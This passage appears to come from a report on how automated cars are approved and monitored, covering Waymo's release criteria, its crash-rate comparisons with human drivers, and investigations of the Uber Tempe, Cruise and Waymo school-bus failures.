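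He finds that the regulation responds in three ways. Design domains limit where the car may drive. Scenario tests examine the whole car's behaviour instead of the mechanisms inside its components. Road tests and monitoring after sale continue the assessment into ordinary use, which removes the boundary between testing and deployment. In his view, the approval process never resolves the uncertainty, and the public become subjects in a "continuously extended laboratory".

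Rare failures support his point about uncertainty, because no developer can drive enough test miles to resolve it before deployment. His comparison with an experiment also raises the question of consent, since cyclists near a robotaxi haven't agreed to take part, while its passengers have at least chosen to ride.

Regulators can argue that waiting would not remove the uncertainty, because some of the evidence comes only from use. *Closing the Gaps*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, argues for regulated deployment that keeps the remaining risk acceptable while further evidence reduces the uncertainty. Similarly, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the UN rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. Delay could also cause harm if automated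 cars turn out to be safer than human drivers.

The value of this answer depends on what monitoring can detect. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50,000 miles a year, 50 million miles in total. If they matched the US death rate for human drivers, they would cause about 0.5 deaths a year. Cars ten times as dangerous would cause about five, and a regulator would probably notice. But the first year's deaths would hardly distinguish cars twice as dangerous from cars that matched the human rate. The more dangerous cars would cause no more than one death about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for the others.

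Starting with a small fleet limits the harm in any one year, but the regulator also learns more slowly whether the system is safe. With 100 cars, the dangerous system would take ten years to cause the same five deaths. If deaths were the only evidence, exposing the problem would take about as many deaths however slowly the fleet grew. Monitored release saves lives only if the regulator can learn from less serious events and is prepared to act on them.

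The reports also have to reach someone who can see patterns across them. In *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules*, the European Transport Safety Council complains that the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving assisted and automated driving. If the same weakness in a detector causes one crash in each of five countries, each country's authority may regard its crash as an isolated event. The United States requires less before deployment, but manufacturers there have to report such crashes to one national agency.

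In October 2026, the European Commission presented research to the UN group on warning signs that appear before a crash. Two indicators, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision at current speeds, helped to separate crashes from normal driving in a set of recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance scored 0.883 and time scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time.

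The recordings came from cars with human drivers, so automated cars may produce different warning signs. Both indicators also require measuring the other vehicle or person. If the car calculates them from its own perception and misses a pedestrian who steps back just in time, it records no near miss. To find such cases, the manufacturer would have to keep some of the raw sensor data, including data from journeys that seemed uneventful, and have people or a separate, more capable detector check it.

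## What has use on public roads shown that earlier evidence did not?

Waymo has published both why it thought its robotaxis were ready and what they did afterwards, so its fleet allows the fullest comparison of the two. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By then its cars had driven over 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), mostly with a trained operator ready to take over. Human drivers cause an average of about 0.2 deaths over that distance, so the test miles could not show whether the cars would kill fewer people.

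### What Waymo argued before release

The case for release therefore relied on a process for judging risk, which *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes. The paper adds that monitoring after release would show whether the cars met the metrics used to approve their release.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software, enters a new area or changes the vehicle. Five of them bear most directly on how the car perceives and drives:

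- **Collision avoidance:** In simulated conflicts that other road users start, the car has to do well against a model of an alert human driver who is looking at the danger.
- **Predicted collision risk:** Engineers estimate crashes per million miles at each level of severity and compare them with human rates. They use real crashes and simulations of how near misses could have ended.
- **Road rules:** Engineers turn traffic law into testable requirements with minimum scores.
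- **High-severity scenarios:** Reviewers check how well the tests cover foreseeable dangerous situations, and how often new ones still turn up.
- **Field safety:** Staff monitor the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service.

The other seven criteria cover matters such as cybersecurity, hazard analysis and cars that block traffic. No formula combines the twelve, because Favarò and colleagues think the risks cannot yet be totalled entirely in numbers. A specialist reports on each criterion to a committee of senior managers, and a Safety Board makes the decision. The board also decides how many miles the fleet may drive, in which cities, and how gradually the new software reaches the cars.

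All of these people work for Waymo. The paper describes what Waymo measures but gives no numerical targets, so outsiders cannot tell what score Waymo requires or check whether the crash rate it predicted for a release matched the actual rate.

In an earlier study that it made public, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. Waymo reports that the simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and avoided 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Because people had caused these crashes, the study could not show mistakes that only an automated car would make.

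### What 271 million miles have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table compares their crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. The ranges are calculated from the crash counts using the Poisson method, which is standard for rare events. They don't include any uncertainty in the human rate.

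| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injury, in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injury, in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, found a 96% reduction in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions after 56.7 million miles, with a range of 87% to 99%. The reduction was smaller, at 48%, for injury crashes in which another driver hit the robotaxi from behind or the robotaxi hit the car ahead.

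Whether the comparison is fair depends mainly on the human figures. Waymo takes them from police reports in the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars involves two drivers whose miles are both in the human total.

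People fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If every injury crash were reported, the expected number for human drivers would drop from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's 183 would still be 74% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those comparisons slightly less favorable to its cars.

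ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* raises another objection, that the human average includes old cars without modern safety features. Waymo cites a study that addresses this, which it did with the insurer Swiss Re using insurance claims covering 25 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall and 90% lower than for drivers of recent models, so newer cars would explain little of the difference.

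The competent and careful driver in the UN rules would be a stricter benchmark for Waymo than the average driver. But even if such drivers crashed half as often as the average, they would have had about 29 serious crashes over this distance, far more than Waymo's three.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not real crashes, then kept only the crashes it judged a person would normally have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes from Waymo's driverless operation, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The injury-crash rate was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

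The results varied by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The analysis was independent, but Waymo supplied the crash reports and the mileage. Other companies have to report crashes but not miles, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said the data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion".

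### Why there is still no firm claim about deaths

Waymo's fleet has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test without deaths would require, but its record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The robotaxi did not cause the crash, but the comparison counts crashes regardless of fault.

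A fleet with the national death rate for human drivers would have at most one death in 271 million miles about a fifth of the time, so a record that good would not be convincing evidence that a fleet is safer. If Waymo's true rate is 80% below the human one, it would need about 580 million miles to have a good chance of showing that its rate is lower. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistical claim about deaths and does not report deaths separately.

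The record also has limits that more miles in the same places would not remove. It covers only ordinary streets in cities with hardly any snow, and excludes motorways, where speeds are higher. Waymo already carries passengers in other cities and plans to start in London and Munich.

### Hazards that the design left out

Crash rates do not show why a system fails; that takes an investigation. The best-known investigation followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 metres away. Hard braking would have stopped the car in about 30 metres.

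Uber's software switched several times between classifying the woman crossing the road as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. At each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily into the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not provided for people crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, it delayed braking for another second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was looking at a phone.

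The system detected the pedestrian but kept changing its classification, which made its prediction useless. A test that measured only whether the detector found an object in each image would have given it a good score. A closed-loop test on a track, with someone pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crossing, could have exposed the fault before anyone was at risk. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

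In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The car's perception failed to keep track of the person underneath it, but its planned safety response, pulling over, made the injury worse. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, and an engineer could have tested the manoeuvre thousands of times without finding a fault. A hazard analysis of what might be under or in front of the car before it moved again would have been more useful than such tests. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to collisions, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December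 2024.

A milder crash happened in 2024, when an empty Waymo car drove into a wooden pole beside an alley in Phoenix. The software had detected the pole but had given it a low score for potential damage, and the map showed no kerb in front of it. Detecting every pole would not have prevented the crash. Waymo recalled its fleet, and in 2025 it issued another recall over collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers.

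### School buses and a requirement that already existed

American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. This situation is foreseeable, and Waymo's release criteria include testing against traffic law, but in autumn 2025 its cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. A long-standing feature made the cars move if they were blocking a bus or other priority vehicle. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. As a result, the software could misclassify a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and make the car drive on.

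The prediction was wrong, and the planner gave it priority over the duty to wait. Perception tests on recorded images could not have found this failure, because the car had initially responded to the bus. A simulated scenario that ended as soon as the car stopped would also have missed it. Waymo would have needed closed-loop tests that included other traffic and ran until the bus had retracted its stop arm, and would have had to repeat them after changing the prediction software.

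The staged release did not expose the fault in time either. Waymo installed the software widely in mid-September, and the first known incident was on 22 September. Waymo detected that incident through its field monitoring and had received no citation for it. Media reports prompted the American regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known incident. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, which already had the corrected software.

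At least one of the later violations had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

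Here the car stopped and asked for help when in doubt, but the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. A safety case that relies on remote assistance needs evidence of how often assistants make mistakes, and tests of the car alone cannot provide it. Engineers could also require stronger confirmation before an answer lets the car move, because waiting a few unnecessary seconds does much less harm than passing a bus with children around it.

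On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was complete. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus without being cited, as happened in the first incident.

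### Water, roadworks and a hidden child

Two recalls in 2026 concern conditions that any hazard analysis for a road vehicle should include. In one, NHTSA reports that Waymo's cars could slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. In the other, NHTSA says cars could enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed.

Neither notice specifies which component failed. A car that slows for water has apparently responded to something, so it may have detected the water but misjudged its depth or danger. For the construction zones, the planned correction is software that detects when the car is in one, which suggests that the car did not interpret the scene correctly. It could have detected every cone without recognising that together they closed the road. A test that scores objects one by one would miss this failure, but testing varied closures on a track or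 in simulation could reveal it.

In both cases Waymo narrowed the operational design domain while it worked on a correction. It tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for the first problem, and restricted motorway driving for the second. A developer can narrow the domain within days, provided the cars can recognise the excluded conditions or staff can keep the cars out of them.

Tesla's driving software poses the same problem on a larger scale. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating it after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. These are standard conditions in perception tests. A human driver is supposed to supervise the system, but one who relies on it may notice too late that the cameras' view has become inadequate.

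A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 is harder to classify. NHTSA reports that a Waymo hit and slightly injured a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a primary school at drop-off time. No camera on the car can detect a completely hidden child, so the car's speed beforehand matters more than its detector.

Suppose a child running at 3 metres per second takes two-thirds of a second to cover the 2 metres between the edge of the SUV and the path of the car. At 25 miles per hour, the car travels 7.5 metres in that time and needs about 7.8 metres to stop, even if it brakes hard instantly. At 10 miles per hour, it travels 3 metres and can stop in 1.3 metres. A requirement for such places would therefore set a speed based on what the car cannot see. Simulated tests with hidden pedestrians could check whether a car meets this requirement, but only if the testers also judged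 whether the car should have slowed down before anyone appeared.

### What monitoring can find, and when

Monitoring has measured injury rates that no pre-release test could, and has revealed faults that Waymo's twelve criteria did not catch. Crash statistics would not have revealed the school-bus fault, because it caused no crashes. Waymo found it by looking for violations of a traffic rule, which was possible because the rule was defined.

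The crash record also combines many versions of the software. Waymo pools them because separate records would contain too few crashes for firm conclusions, but pooling can hide a bad release. Suppose one release doubles the injury rate for eight weeks, while the fleet drives 16 million miles. It would add about 11 injury crashes to the total of 183, and the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%. Counted separately, the release would have about 22 injury crashes where 11 were normal, which would be a clear warning.

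Rarer outcomes give no such warning. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, so by the rule of three, a release must drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than they are. Eight weeks of driving would be just enough for that, but far too little to support a claim about deaths. Once the next release is out, the old miles count as evidence only to the extent that the developer can show the new version is at least as safe.

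Better monitoring can shorten the time between the first incident and the correction, which for the school buses was six to eight weeks, depending on the car. Some exposure remains because the first incident has to happen on a public road before anyone can detect it. Someone also has to notice it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, so the city had evidence that did not depend on Waymo's sensors, but most pedestrians and cyclists whom a robotaxi narrowly misses have no such record.
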